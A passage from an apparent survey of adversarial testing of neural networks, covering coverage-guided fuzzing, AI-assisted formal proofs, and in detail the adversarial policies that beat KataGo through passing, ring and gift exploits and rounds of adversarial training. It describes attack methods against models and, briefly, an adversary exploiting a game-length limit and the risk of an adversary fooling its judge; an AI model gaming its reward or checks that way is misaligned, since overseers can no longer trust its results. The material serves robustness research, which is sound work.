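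Kim and colleagues give an example with a single neuron. Two tests with outputs of +10 and −10 give a variance of 100. Adding two tests with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, even though no tests were removed. NLC's designers proposed ignoring any test that doesn't raise the value, but then the result depends on the order of the tests. If the tests at ±5 come first, the variance goes from 25 to 62.5, and if those at ±10 come first, it stays at 100. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, changing the order lowered NLC by up to 10.42%. NLC also has no maximum, so a tester can't use it to decide when to stop. Kim and colleagues accept that it may still be useful for guiding a test generator.

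### Does neuron coverage predict failures?

Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, tested seven coverage measures on language models from BERT (2018) to LLaMA-7B (2023). They added noise to ordinary texts and compared the altered texts that made a model misclassify with those that didn't. If coverage indicated failures, the texts that caused errors should have raised it much more, but they raised it by only 0.32% more than the others. So most of the increase came from the texts being new, and hardly any from the errors.

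Guiding test generation with single-neuron coverage increased the number of texts that fooled the model by 4.56% according to the paper's abstract, and by 3.35% according to its introduction. Either gain is small for a method that must record every neuron's activity. Coverage was better at measuring the variety of the tests. It rose as expected in 26 of 33 combinations of model, task and measure when the tests were more spread out, and in 30 of 33 when they were more evenly divided among the categories.

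*FuzzInsight* (Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner, 2026) compared seven coverage measures for fuzzing image classifiers, using three ways of choosing stored inputs and four sets of images, for a total of 84 combinations. The measures led to similar results but had very different running times. The fastest, which compares the network's internal summary of an image with the average for each category, took about 128 minutes on average. The slowest, which divides each neuron's range into sections, took more than two days. Every combination used a coverage measure, so the study doesn't show whether any of the measures beats mutation without guidance.

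The fuzzer's method for choosing inputs made more difference. With the method from TensorFuzz, only 7% of the starting images led to an error. The method from DeepHunter, another tool, raised this to 65%, and a rule that spreads the mutations more evenly raised it to 78%.

Speed may matter even more. Zhang and Sui ran the whole loop on many inputs at once and found four times as many violations as a one-at-a-time fuzzer did in the same period. Their method also adapted the size of each change, so speed doesn't explain the whole gain, and images are an easier domain than text. Still, the gain is far larger than the few percent that Ren and colleagues got from coverage.

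### Learning a smooth stand-in for the program

In 2018, Dongdong She and colleagues at Columbia University presented NEUZZ, a fuzzer that uses a small neural network to make gradients available for ordinary programs. It collects inputs and the branches each one took, then trains the network to predict the branches from the bytes of the input. Because the network's prediction changes smoothly, while the program's behaviour changes abruptly, NEUZZ can compute how strongly each byte affects the prediction for a chosen branch. It mutates the bytes with the largest effect, runs the real program on the new inputs, stores those that reach new code, and trains the network again.

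As in the method described earlier, the search uses a gradient to choose candidate inputs and runs the real program to check them, but here the gradient comes from a network that imitates the program. The network is informative only about behaviour that the records contain. In the four-character program, every input that starts with B and has the wrong second character follows the same path, so the network has no evidence that the second character matters until a random change happens to produce a U.

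In 2023, Maria-Irina Nicolae, Max Eisele and Andreas Zeller retested NEUZZ and related fuzzers and could not confirm the original claims. Standard coverage-guided fuzzers almost always did better, even after the researchers fixed practical problems in NEUZZ. A standard fuzzer spends no time training a network, so it can run the real program more often. If the predicted gradients are only slightly better than random guesses, those extra runs are more useful.

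### Proving that no input crashes

A fuzzer runs one input at a time, however good its guidance, while a *bounded proof* covers every input up to a set size with a single argument, much as the zero-one principle does for sorting networks.

Suppose a program copies its input byte by byte into a 100-byte buffer and stops when the buffer is full. We can prove that it never writes outside the buffer by showing that the write position, counting from 0, is below 100 before the first write, and that if it is below 100 before one write, it is also below 100 before the next. This proof covers inputs of every length. If the programmer forgot to check for a full buffer, the proof fails at the 101st byte, and any 101-byte input is a counterexample.

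Proofs about real programs used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports on a project with the company Theorem in which the language model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continuously fuzzes open-source software, and already had fuzz tests, which are short programs that pass the fuzzer's bytes to the library. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), an article on a Russian technology news site, explains that the project converted these tests into formal statements, which Claude had to prove for every input of up to 64 MB, a set so large that the number of inputs has more than 150 million digits.

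The proofs are about 180 million lines long. While trying to write them, Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes. One, in the widely used XML-reading library libexpat, was a buffer overflow like the one in the 100-byte example. Finding these bugs in libraries that had passed their fuzz tests is direct evidence that coverage-guided fuzzing leaves errors in well-tested programs.

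*Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes proofs for 239 fuzz tests, each showing that the test program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed check. A library could still return wrong answers, or fail when another program calls it in a way that the fuzz tests never do. The proofs also assume mathematical models of Linux and of RISC-V, a processor design much less common than x86 and easier to model. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, presented a machine-checked proof for a complete x86 program under Linux, so the restriction to RISC-V may not last.

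### Fuzzing a program that has a proof

Fuzzing can still find errors in whatever a proof leaves out. An example is lean-zip, a version of the compression library zlib that ten AI agents wrote in Lean, a language for both programs and machine-checked proofs. One of its main theorems is that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than a gigabyte gives back the original. This would also be true of a program that never made anything smaller, but lean-zip has further proofs about the compression method itself.

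*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes using an AI agent to fuzz a program after removing its theorems and documentation, so that the agent wouldn't know the code had proofs. Sixteen fuzzers made 105.8 million runs in about 19 hours. They found no memory errors in the proved code, but they found two bugs elsewhere.

One bug was in the code that reads ZIP archives, which had no proofs. This code used the size written in the file without checking it, so a 156-byte archive with a listed size of several exabytes made it run out of memory. The other was in Lean's own supporting code, which every Lean proof relies on being correct. To store n bytes, this code reserves n + 24 bytes. The total is a 64-bit number, which wraps round to zero after 2⁶⁴ − 1, so a request for 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes reserved only 23. The program could then write far past the end of the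 reserved memory. Every version of Lean up to that point had this bug.

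## Training an adversary by reinforcement learning

The searches described so far look for one bad input, such as a sum, a chess position or a string of bytes. Some failures appear only after a long series of inputs, each depending on the target's last reply. In one of its wins against KataGo, Wang and colleagues' opponent began the winning plan at move 20 and made about 85 moves to carry it out. KataGo could still have escaped until move 189.

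If a plan takes 50 moves and one legal move in five fits it at each turn, random play completes the plan about once in 10³⁵ games. A fixed list of moves wouldn't work either, because it fails as soon as the target replies unexpectedly.

An *adversary* avoids both problems because the tester searches for a strategy, a rule that picks a move in any position. The strategy is a neural network, and *reinforcement learning* adjusts its weights by trial and error so that choices that led to a reward become more likely. When the network happens to win, it learns to assign a higher value to the kind of position that came just before the win. It then chooses moves that lead to such positions, wins more often, and learns to assign higher values to the positions a step earlier. Programmers build a tablebase backwards from checkmate in a similar way, but training covers only positions that the two players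 reach. Training uses gradients only with respect to the adversary's own weights, which the tester always has.

The tester also freezes the target, so that its strategy never changes during training. This turns a two-player game into a one-player problem. Suppose the adversary does a in situation s, the target does b, and T gives the chance that the two actions lead to situation s′. Then the adversary faces the probabilities

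P(s′ | s, a) = Σ π(b | s) × T(s′ | s, a, b)

where the sum runs over the target's possible actions and π(b | s) is the fixed chance that the target chooses b. The adversary doesn't need to know π, since it can learn from the results of its games. The best strategy in this one-player problem is the best response to the target, which testers can calculate exactly only for much smaller games.

### Contests between simulated robots

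Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) used this method in *Adversarial Policies* on targets that control simulated robots. In one contest, a blocker tries to stop a runner from crossing a finish line. Other researchers had already trained the targets against old copies of their opponents for between 680 million and 1.36 billion time steps. Gleave and colleagues froze these targets and gave each adversary black-box access to its target's actions. The adversary got a reward only at the end of a contest, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a draw. It trained for 20 million steps, less than 3% of the number used to train its target. This took about eight hours on four processor cores.

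The ordinary blocker stopped the runner 47% of the time, and the adversary stopped it 86% of the time. The adversary lay on the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched.

To find out why, Gleave and colleagues blinded the runner by replacing its information about the blocker's position with a constant. The blinded runner did worse against the ordinary blocker, which now stopped it 78% of the time, but it beat the adversary 99% of the time. So the adversary had been winning by influencing what the runner observed. Unfamiliar behaviour alone wasn't enough, because blockers that lay still or moved at random stopped the runner less than 1% of the time.

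The attack was weaker where the adversary had less freedom. In a sumo contest, a robot that falls over loses, so the adversary couldn't lie down and learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One target usually fell over while trying to tackle the adversary, but against two others the adversary won only 62% and 45% of contests, fewer than ordinary opponents won. It did much worse when the wrestlers were four-legged robots, whose joints give the opponent fewer numbers to observe.

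A slight change in a walking robot's movements can make it fall, but an attack on a Go program works only if the program chooses a wrong move, and the program can use lookahead to check its first choice. KataGo was therefore a much harder test of the method.

### Training against a frozen KataGo

KataGo learned by playing against itself. Wang and colleagues kept most of its training procedure but replaced one of the two players with a frozen copy of KataGo, an arrangement they call victim-play.

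1. Give the adversary a network with random weights.
2. Play many games between the adversary and the frozen target. The adversary picks its moves with a tree search of 600 visits.
3. Train the adversary only on the positions where it was its turn. Its policy network learns to predict the moves that the tree search preferred, and its value network learns to predict who won.
4. When the adversary wins more than a set share of its games, replace the target with a stronger version.
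5. Repeat from step 2.

Training the adversary on the target's moves as well as its own would have taught it to imitate the player it was supposed to beat. Wang and colleagues started from random weights because their rules allowed only gray-box access, which excludes copying KataGo's weights, and because a copy of KataGo might just have become a slightly better Go player. The adversary's network is also small, and running it once takes about 1/48 of the computation of running the target's network once.

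A random network loses every game to KataGo, so at first it would learn nothing from the result alone. KataGo's training procedure also trains the network to predict other facts, such as who will own each point at the end, and it can learn these from games it loses. A *curriculum*, a series of increasingly strong targets, also helped the adversary start learning. KataGo's developers publish its networks from every stage of training, so the main run could start against a very early one. It moved through ten more networks without lookahead, then gave the last of them 2 visits per move, then 4, 8 and so on up to 131,072. To move on, the adversary had to win more than 50% of its games at first, and 75% from the 2-visit stage.

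### A tree search that predicts the target

Ordinary lookahead is designed for an opponent who looks for the best reply. This is sensible against an unknown player, but an adversary can do better because it can predict the target's moves by querying its network.

Wang and colleagues therefore changed how the search handles the target's turns. On those turns, it draws a move at random with the probabilities given by the target's own policy network. On the adversary's turns, it picks the move with the highest sum of average value and bonus, as ordinary lookahead does, using the adversary's own networks. The averages and visit counts leave out unfinished positions where the target is to move.

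Suppose the adversary can set a trap that gives it a 95% chance of winning, or 1% if the target finds one particular reply. Ordinary lookahead would eventually settle on that reply and value the trap at about 0.01. If the target's policy network gives the reply a probability of only 2%, the adversarial version of the search values the trap at 0.98 × 0.95 + 0.02 × 0.01, or about 0.93, and sets it.

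The prediction is exact for a target that plays directly from its policy network. A target with lookahead plays better than its policy network, so the adversary underestimates its strength. Wang and colleagues tried three versions with different trade-offs between accuracy and compute.

| Version | How it predicts the target's reply | Runs of the target's network per reply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| S (sample) | Draws from the policy network | 1 |
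| S++ | Averages the policy over rotated and mirrored boards first, as KataGo does | up to 8 |
| R (recursive) | Runs the target's own lookahead | the target's visits, for example 4,096 |

An adversary using version R with 600 visits of its own would need about 2.5 million visits per move against a target that uses 4,096. Wang and colleagues trained with version S and used R mainly to measure how much performance they lost with S's cruder prediction.

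An adversary using S++ makes some mistakes that version R can avoid. In 50 games against KataGo with a million visits per move, the S++ adversary lost nine, and a Go expert on the team found that it had been winning in five of those. The team then ran R from the adversary's last winning position in each of the five games, with different amounts of simulated lookahead. R found the right move in two positions with ten simulated visits, in three with 100, and in all five with 100,000. So a rough simulation can correct some mistakes with a small fraction of the compute a full one needs.

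### The passing exploit

The first adversary beat KataGo in 1,047 of 1,048 games when KataGo played without lookahead. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo without lookahead plays like a weak professional. Training the adversary took the equivalent of 20.4 days on one V100 GPU. Training KataGo took at least 15,881 days by the same measure, so the adversary used at most 0.13% as much computation.

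The adversary won by getting KataGo to end the game too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass. Under the computer scoring rules in these games, a player gets a point for each of their stones on the board and for each empty point in a region that only their stones border. An empty region that touches both colours counts for nobody. The adversary secured one corner, let KataGo spread over the rest of the board, and left a few stray stones inside KataGo's area. KataGo could have captured them easily, but it passed instead. The adversary then passed too, and most of KataGo's area was worth nothing because the stray stones bordered it.

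In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost in 247 and won the three in which it didn't pass. Just after its last move, it estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5% and predicted a win by about 135 points on average, when it was about to lose by about 86.

*Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023) reports that some Go players objected that this was not a real exploit, because two people would agree that the stray stones were dead and KataGo would win. But KataGo receives the scoring rules as part of its input. It had trained on these rules more than on any others, and Wang and colleagues had switched off the optional settings that make it pass in a more human way. With the game's result as the oracle, each of these passes is a provable error, though a narrow one, since it depends on a scoring rule that people rarely use.

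A small amount of lookahead removes the adversary's advantage. With 8 visits, KataGo lost 15% of games when the adversary used version S and 88% when it used version R. With 16 visits, KataGo lost 8% of games even to version R, and with 32 visits it lost none.

### The patch and the flaw behind it

Wang and colleagues then barred KataGo from passing until its only legal moves were inside territory that the opponent could never take. The patched program was about as strong as before, and won 461 of 1,000 games against the unpatched one when both had 2,048 visits. The passing adversary lost all 1,000 games it played against the patched program.

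The team then repeated the training with the patch in place throughout the curriculum. The new adversary won all 1,048 games against patched KataGo when KataGo played without lookahead. It won by capturing the large ring-shaped groups that KataGo misjudges, and it never used the passing trick. Without this second run, a tester would have had good reason to think the patch had solved the problem.

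The new adversary also won all 1,000 games against the unpatched program, so the patch had not created this weakness. The first run had missed it because an adversary is rewarded for winning by any method. Once it could win 99.9% of games with a simple trick, nothing in its training encouraged it to look for another. Such runs therefore tend to find the flaw that is easiest to learn and miss the others until the tester removes that flaw.

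The patch also introduced a flaw. In some positions, whichever player moves next between two opposing groups loses stones, so the right move is to pass. The patch prevents KataGo from passing there, so it has to make the losing move. Wang and colleagues found this with a third adversary, which they trained from an early KataGo network instead of random weights. It beat the patched program by repeatedly setting up such positions, but lost to the unpatched one. The starting weights evidently affected which of the two flaws the training found.

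### How the ring trick works

Go players take turns placing stones on the crossings of a grid, and the stones never move. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group. A group's liberties are the empty points next to it, and the opponent captures the whole group by filling the last one. A surrounded group is therefore in danger unless it can break out, capture some of the surrounding stones, or enclose enough empty space to be permanently safe.

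The adversary begins by placing a small square of four stones in one part of the board, where they look lost. KataGo surrounds them, and its surrounding stones eventually join into a ring. The adversary, which has been playing harmless-looking moves elsewhere, then slowly builds a wall outside the ring. The ring is now trapped between the adversary's stones inside and outside it, and is running out of liberties. For most of this time, KataGo could save the ring with a simple move, but it keeps playing elsewhere because it rates the ring as safe.

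In one game that Wang and colleagues describe, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 90% before move 10, and a strong human player would also have had a large advantage by then. The adversary placed its four stones starting at move 20 and began the encirclement at move 74. Until the adversary's move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with moves that, according to the team's expert, a person who had played for a few months might find. After that KataGo's position was lost, though the game went on for another 109 moves.

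David Wu, who created KataGo, has suggested that this blind spot comes from counting the same liberties more than once. The network works out a group's liberties by passing information from each point to its neighbours. In a ring, the information can travel all the way round, and the network may have no way to tell that it has already counted those liberties. A ring with five liberties might then look as if it had ten or fifteen. This hypothesis fits the finding that KataGo's judgement changes dramatically when one stone breaks the ring. It also explains why KataGo never learned better from its own games, in which such rings are very rare.

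The adversary learned this trick in stages. The team's expert reviewed games from successive points in training and found that the early wins came from various small captures with no clear pattern. After about 220 million training steps, the adversary was getting KataGo to build one very large group with few liberties, usually not a ring, and capturing it at once. That worked only against programs without lookahead. From about 270 million steps it mostly used rings, but it still struggled against lookahead until nearly 500 million. By then it had learned to set traps that closed several moves before the capture, so KataGo had to look further ahead to notice them. This is roughly the progress one would expect if the network learns a long plan from the end backwards.

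### Results against lookahead

The final ring adversary took 2,223 GPU-days to train, 14% of KataGo's total. It used 600 visits per move in all the games below.

| Target | Target's visits per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patched KataGo | none | 1,048 | 100% |
| Patched KataGo | 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| Unpatched KataGo | 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| Unpatched KataGo | 1 million | 50 | 82% |
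| Unpatched KataGo | 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is superhuman above 128 visits. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer. The last two win rates are less precise than the others, because 36 wins in 50 games are compatible with a true rate of about 58% to 83%. To finish those games in a reasonable time, the team ran the search on up to 1,024 processor threads at once, which makes a program somewhat weaker than it would be with the same number of visits on one thread.

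Lookahead does help KataGo. The expert picked ten positions from lost games in which KataGo, with 1,600 visits, had missed its last chance to win. With 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight of them. But the later adversary had trained against stronger targets and set deeper traps. In 25 games against a target with 1,600 visits, an earlier version of the adversary captured the ring an average of 6.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to save it. In 25 games against a target with ten million visits, the final version took an average of 8.4 moves. The team also gave KataGo a billion visits on five positions from games it had lost with a million visits per move, and it still chose a losing move in all five.

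These are the same kind of errors that Haque and colleagues found in Leela's chess endings, where lookahead fails until it gets past the positions the network misjudges. Here, though, the adversary had learned to choose positions where that takes a very long time.

The adversary did best when its lookahead used 128 to 600 visits, and more visits left its results the same or slightly worse. It also makes mistakes that a good player would not. The expert studied ten of its losses, and in all of them it had built the ring, or a ring with one stone missing. In four it could have captured the ring but didn't, partly because its predictions ignored KataGo's lookahead. In the other six, KataGo broke through the wall, though often with moves it might well have played without seeing any danger.

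### Other programs and human players

Wang and colleagues ran the adversary, without further training, against two other superhuman programs. It won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero, which used up to 40,000 visits per move, and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo, which used 80,000. These wins suggest that the exploit does not depend on some accident in KataGo's weights. The adversary's tree search was still predicting KataGo's moves, so it repeatedly mispredicted these programs' replies. The win rates are low, but the best human players almost never beat either program.

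Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, did far better after learning the trick from the adversary's games. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on KGS, an online Go server. The program was a version of KataGo run by someone unconnected with the team. Pelrine won even after giving it nine extra stones at the start, enough for a human professional to beat practically anyone. Pelrine also beat both KataGo and Leela Zero with 100,000 visits per move. Other people have since used the trick against three more strong programs, ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai.

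The contrast between 6% and 14 out of 15 suggests that the trained network had learned how KataGo responds to particular moves, while Pelrine had learned that these programs misjudge rings and could adapt when a program responded in a new way.

The adversary transferred badly even to other versions of KataGo. One that beat the strongest network did poorly against a much weaker, very early one. The expert's explanation is that the early network plays many unnecessary defensive moves when it is ahead, as human beginners do, and some of them happen to save the ring. As the passing adversary specialised in beating the newest network, its success rate against an older one also fell, to about 22%. A trained adversary's failure against a program is therefore weak evidence that the program lacks the flaw.

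### Why the adversary loses to amateurs

A novice Go player on the team beat the ring adversary with both colours, by 36.5 and 65.5 points, and beat the passing adversary by much more. The team also let the public play the ring adversary on KGS for a month. After more than 2,300 games, it had a rank of about 17 kyu, a beginner's grade. The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats every human player, and ordinary human players beat the adversary, so the relationship is *non-transitive*, as in rock-paper-scissors.

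This result is odd under the Elo rating system, which gives each player one number and predicts results from the difference between two players' numbers. A player who wins 97.3% of games against another should be rated about 620 points higher, since 400 × log₁₀(0.973 / 0.027) ≈ 623. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo with 512 visits has a rating of about 4,500, over 600 points above the best human player. The adversary won 97.3% of its games against KataGo with 4,096 visits, which is stronger, so its rating would have to be above 5,100. No human, let alone a novice, would have a realistic chance against a player with that rating.

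Wang and colleagues use the adversary's losses to beginners to distinguish an exploit from stronger play. A better training method might produce a program that beat KataGo after using less computation, which would be an important result. But a stronger player would also beat the players whom KataGo beats. Since the adversary loses to beginners, its wins must come from a specific weakness in KataGo.

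The adversary predicted KataGo's moves even when it played people, so a version that could predict a particular person might do better. Wang and colleagues doubt that such a version would win much more, given how poorly the adversary transferred between versions of KataGo.

The sample games on the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, also look nothing like strong play. Against KataGo with ten million visits, the adversary won six of the eight games shown, by 89.5 to 167.5 points, and lost the other two by 127.5 and 282.5 points, on a board with 361 intersections. It gives away most of the board to set up one capture and loses heavily if the capture fails.

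### A learned best response to AlphaZero

At about the same time, Timbers, Bard and colleagues at DeepMind developed a similar method in *Approximate Exploitability* (2022) to measure worst-case weakness in games too big for the exact calculation that Johanson and colleagues carried out in poker. They trained a network to approximate the best response to a frozen target, with a tree search that chooses the target's moves using the target's own policy. For games with hidden cards, the search also calculates how likely each possible hand is, given the target's play so far, and samples from those hands.

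The target's losses to such an opponent set a lower limit on its exploitability, because a true best response would do at least as well. In Go, White gets 6.5 extra points for moving second, so there are no draws, and two perfect players who had each colour equally often would each win half their games. The value of the game to the target is therefore 0.5. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, KataGo with 4,096 visits won 2.7% of its games against the ring adversary. If each player had each colour equally often, KataGo's exploitability is at least 0.5 − 0.027 = 0.473, out of a possible 0.5. The passing adversary lost every game to patched KataGo, so it sets no useful limit for that program, even though the ring adversary later beat the same program every time.

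Timbers and colleagues first checked their method in games small enough to compute an exact best response. In seven small games, their learned opponents won 94.9% to 99.9% of what an exact best response would have won against reasonable but imperfect strategies. In two-player limit Texas hold'em, they won 90% of what an exact best response would have won against a player who acts at random.

The results were worse in no-limit poker, where players may bet any amount. The learned opponent won 1,259 thousandths of a big blind per hand against a reconstruction of Slumbot, a strong program. An earlier method that used hand-written poker rules won over 4,000 against the original Slumbot when its designers restricted it to checking and calling in the first two betting rounds. If the reconstruction is faithful, the more general learned method found less than a third of the weakness that the cruder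 search had exposed.

For Go, Timbers and colleagues attacked two replicas of AlphaZero that used 800 simulated games, or visits, per move. The learned opponent won about 40% of games against the stronger replica and about 20% against the weaker one, which won only 23.25% of its games against the stronger. Timbers and colleagues conclude that direct matches are a poor guide to worst-case weakness, which agrees with the earlier results from poker. But the 40% and 20% figures are lower limits on how often each replica can be beaten, and a longer or better search could have changed their order.

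Timbers and colleagues then improved the search by training first against a target with 1 simulation per move and raising this in steps to 10, 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800. The learned opponent's success rate rose from 20–40% to around 90%. Wang and colleagues instead read the published curves as showing 90% against a target without lookahead and 65% against one with 800 visits. On either reading, the first result was far too low because of the order of training rather than any strength in the target.

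Wang and colleagues estimate that the replica with 800 visits plays somewhere between the level of the world's 300th-best player and slightly above the best, but nobody outside DeepMind can play against it to check. In their 2023 article, Gleave and colleagues argue that two teams' success against two programs is strong evidence of a weakness in the AlphaZero design itself. It is good evidence for Go, but neither team tested a strong program for chess or a similar board game, and rings are peculiar to Go.

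### What the method needs

The target has to stay the same while the adversary trains. This is realistic for many systems, since developers often test a model and then freeze it before release. The tester also has to be able to play a huge number of games against the target. The ring adversary needed about a million games, and its tree search also needed the target's policy network. With only black-box access, the tester can train a second network to imitate the target, as Timbers and colleagues suggest, but its predictions will be less accurate.

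Having many weaker targets to train against matters almost as much. KataGo was convenient because its developers publish its old networks and anyone can reduce its lookahead. Someone testing a program with only one public version and fixed lookahead would have to find another way to start training an adversary from a random network.

The adversary's reward must also come from the target's errors. Go and the robot contests meet this requirement because one player's win is the other's loss and the rules decide who won. Gleave and colleagues left out cooperative tasks such as driving because even a perfect driver can't always avoid a car that is trying to cause a crash, so a crash wouldn't prove that the target made a mistake. When no rule decides whether an output is wrong, as with much of what language models write, the tester has to build a judge first, and the adversary may learn to fool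 the judge instead of finding real errors.

Computation is usually the largest requirement. An adversary for a robot took eight hours on four processor cores, and the passing adversary took 20 GPU-days. The ring adversary took the equivalent of six years on one GPU, and Timbers and colleagues used about 130 specialised chips for each of their experiments. Most of the computation goes into running the target. The ring adversary used 14% of KataGo's training computation but played less than 2% as many games, because in the last stages of its curriculum the target used up to 131,072 visits per move. Much of that computation came after the flaw was clear. A version trained with 4.7% as much computation as KataGo won 64.6% of its games against patched KataGo with 4,096 visits, and one with 7.6% won 94%.

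## Searching again after the target has been repaired

After a search finds a counterexample, developers usually repair the target, and the tester has to check whether the repair worked. A *fixed test* replays the old attack against the repaired version. An *adaptive test* runs the search again on the repaired version, so it can find new attacks that get around the repair.

The program that loses any carry passing through eight or more columns gets 999,999,999 + 1 wrong. If a tester reports this, the programmer might add a line that returns 1,000,000,000 for that one sum, and the program would then pass that test. But there are 4.5 billion nine-column carry chains, and a tester who draws another one at random will find the fault again on the first try.

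Rerunning the old attack proves that the repair failed if the attack still works. Otherwise, the tester learns only that the repair covers an example the developers had when they made it. For example, KataGo's passing patch completely stopped the passing adversary, but not the adversary that Wang and colleagues then trained against the patched program.

An adversary trained before the repair is a little more flexible than an old sum, because it chooses its moves in reply to the target's. But its networks still steer towards positions that the target misjudged before the repair.

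### Ring positions in KataGo's training

KataGo's developers couldn't fix the ring flaw with a simple rule like the one against passing, so they used *adversarial training*, which adds counterexamples to the training data. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure. From December 2022, 0.08% of KataGo's games against itself started from hand-written positions based on the ring adversary's strategy. KataGo plays these positions out, so its network trains on the outcomes of rings, which had rarely come up in its games before. The share of such games later grew to a few tenths of a percent as players online found other ring positions.

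By May 2023 the repair looked good on a fixed test. According to *Early adversarial training*, a page on the attack project's website, the new network beat the original ring adversary in 1,882 of 2,000 games without lookahead. The earlier network had lost every game under those conditions.

Wang and colleagues then resumed training the adversary against the May 2023 network. After another 1,155 GPU-days, about half the compute used to train the original adversary, it won 188 of 400 games (47%) against KataGo with 4,096 visits and 7 of 40 with 100,000 visits. It still won by capturing a ring, but it now built the ring in the middle of one side of the board instead of in a corner. This suggests that KataGo had learned to handle particular rings but not rings in general.

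### The gift exploit

Tseng and colleagues continued the work with KataGo's strongest network of December 2023, which had received about 3.3 times as much adversarial training as the May network. They hoped to find a different kind of attack, so they started one adversary from an early version in the original run, which could beat KataGo when KataGo played without lookahead but had not yet learned to use rings.

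After a further 1,697 GPU-days of training, this adversary won 91% of games against KataGo playing with 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues estimate that the network is superhuman with 64 or more visits. The adversary's total training used 6% as much computation as KataGo's.

The adversary won by getting KataGo to give away two stones. This is sometimes safe, because the opponent captures the two stones with a single stone, which the player can immediately capture in return. Here, though, the recapture would restore an earlier board position, which most rule sets forbid to prevent endless loops. The adversary sets this up next to one of its dead groups, so that capturing the two stones brings the group back to life.

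KataGo receives the rule as part of its input, and it would gain nothing from the gift even without the rule. A KataGo developer, commenting on *Beyond the Board*, the team's article about the work, reported that the network's predictions in these positions stay the same when the rule changes. The developer's best guess is that similar shapes are common and nearly always harmless, so the network hasn't learned the one order of moves in which they matter.

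The blind spot is only two or three moves deep, so lookahead corrects it much more easily than it corrects a misjudged ring. The adversary's win rate fell sharply above about 1,000 visits. Pelrine, the team's Go expert, reproduced the trick against KataGo at one visit but failed at 256 and 512.

The oracle also caused trouble in this run, because KataGo's training procedure stops very long games and scores the board as it stands. The adversary learned to prolong games until they reached the limit, and Tseng and colleagues worried that it could win this way from positions it would have lost if play had continued. They first counted such games as losses, which cut the share of games reaching the limit from 59% to 22%. They then made the penalty larger than the one for the heaviest normal defeat, and the share fell to zero.

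### More rings

The team also trained the May 2023 ring adversary for another 1,098 GPU-days, periodically replacing its target with KataGo's latest network. The resulting adversary won 65% of games against the December 2023 network with 4,096 visits and 27% with 65,536.

In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from both new adversaries to the training data. The repair worked almost perfectly on a fixed test. Against the May 2024 network, the gift adversary's win rate at 512 visits fell from 91% to 0% (200 games), and the ring adversary's at 4,096 visits fell from 65% to 3%.

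Tseng and colleagues trained the May 2023 adversary further against the May 2024 network. This time 293 GPU-days were enough to produce an adversary that won 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536, using larger, oblong rings. The adversary was still improving, but they stopped training because games against a target with so much lookahead took a lot of compute.

The newer network had received more adversarial training, yet the team broke it with about a quarter of the extra computation. It wasn't necessarily weaker, since the new adversary also won 35% of games against the December network at 65,536 visits, while the adversary trained for that network won 27%. Tseng and colleagues guess that the earlier run was slow because it had a long curriculum and happened to settle on a narrow kind of ring that was hard to improve. Pelrine's experience fits this guess. Copying the narrow attack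 took more than 20 attempts against the December network with 512 visits, while the large ring worked on the third attempt, with 4,096 visits.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's developers had been adding positions by hand after each new discovery. Tseng and colleagues automated this cycle, starting from KataGo's 2022 network and the original ring adversary.

1. Train the target further, with 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the latest adversary and the rest against itself. Stop when its results against the adversary level off.
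2. Freeze the new target and train the adversary further against it, until it wins most games at a chosen amount of lookahead or the budget runs out.

Over nine rounds, repairing the target took 282 GPU-days and attacking it took 5,114, about 18 times as much. With 256 visits, each new target soon won more than 95% of its games against the adversary it had trained on, though rarely all of them. With at least 16 visits, it also usually beat the adversaries from earlier rounds. The final target was slightly weaker at ordinary Go than the original network, by an estimated 107 rating points at 4,096 visits, but still far stronger than any human.

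The ninth adversary, trained against this final target, won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Its ring had a very small group of the adversary's own stones inside. All nine adversaries used rings, which differed in size, location and the shape of the inner group. Tseng and colleagues think a person who could defend against one could almost certainly defend against all of them.

### When a stalled search looks like robustness

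The adversaries from rounds 5, 6 and 8 did badly against their own targets when those targets used 16 or more visits. A tester who had stopped after one of these rounds would have had a target that beat every earlier adversary and withstood a new search of 304 to 862 GPU-days. The tester could easily have concluded that the repairs had worked.

The ninth adversary beat all the earlier targets, even with 4,096 visits, so the three targets whose own adversaries had failed still had the flaw, and those searches had missed it. Tseng and colleagues acknowledge that these three may have been somewhat harder to attack, because the ninth adversary improved faster against its own target than the others had. They think it equally plausible that the failed adversaries kept refining the first strategy that partly worked.

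Other rounds nearly failed for reasons unrelated to the target. In round 4, the adversary moved on to the new target at 64 visits and won only 3% of games, with no sign of improvement. It began to learn when the team restarted the curriculum at 4 visits. In round 7, the team planned to stop after 200 million training steps, but the win rate began to rise faster at 190 million, so they continued.

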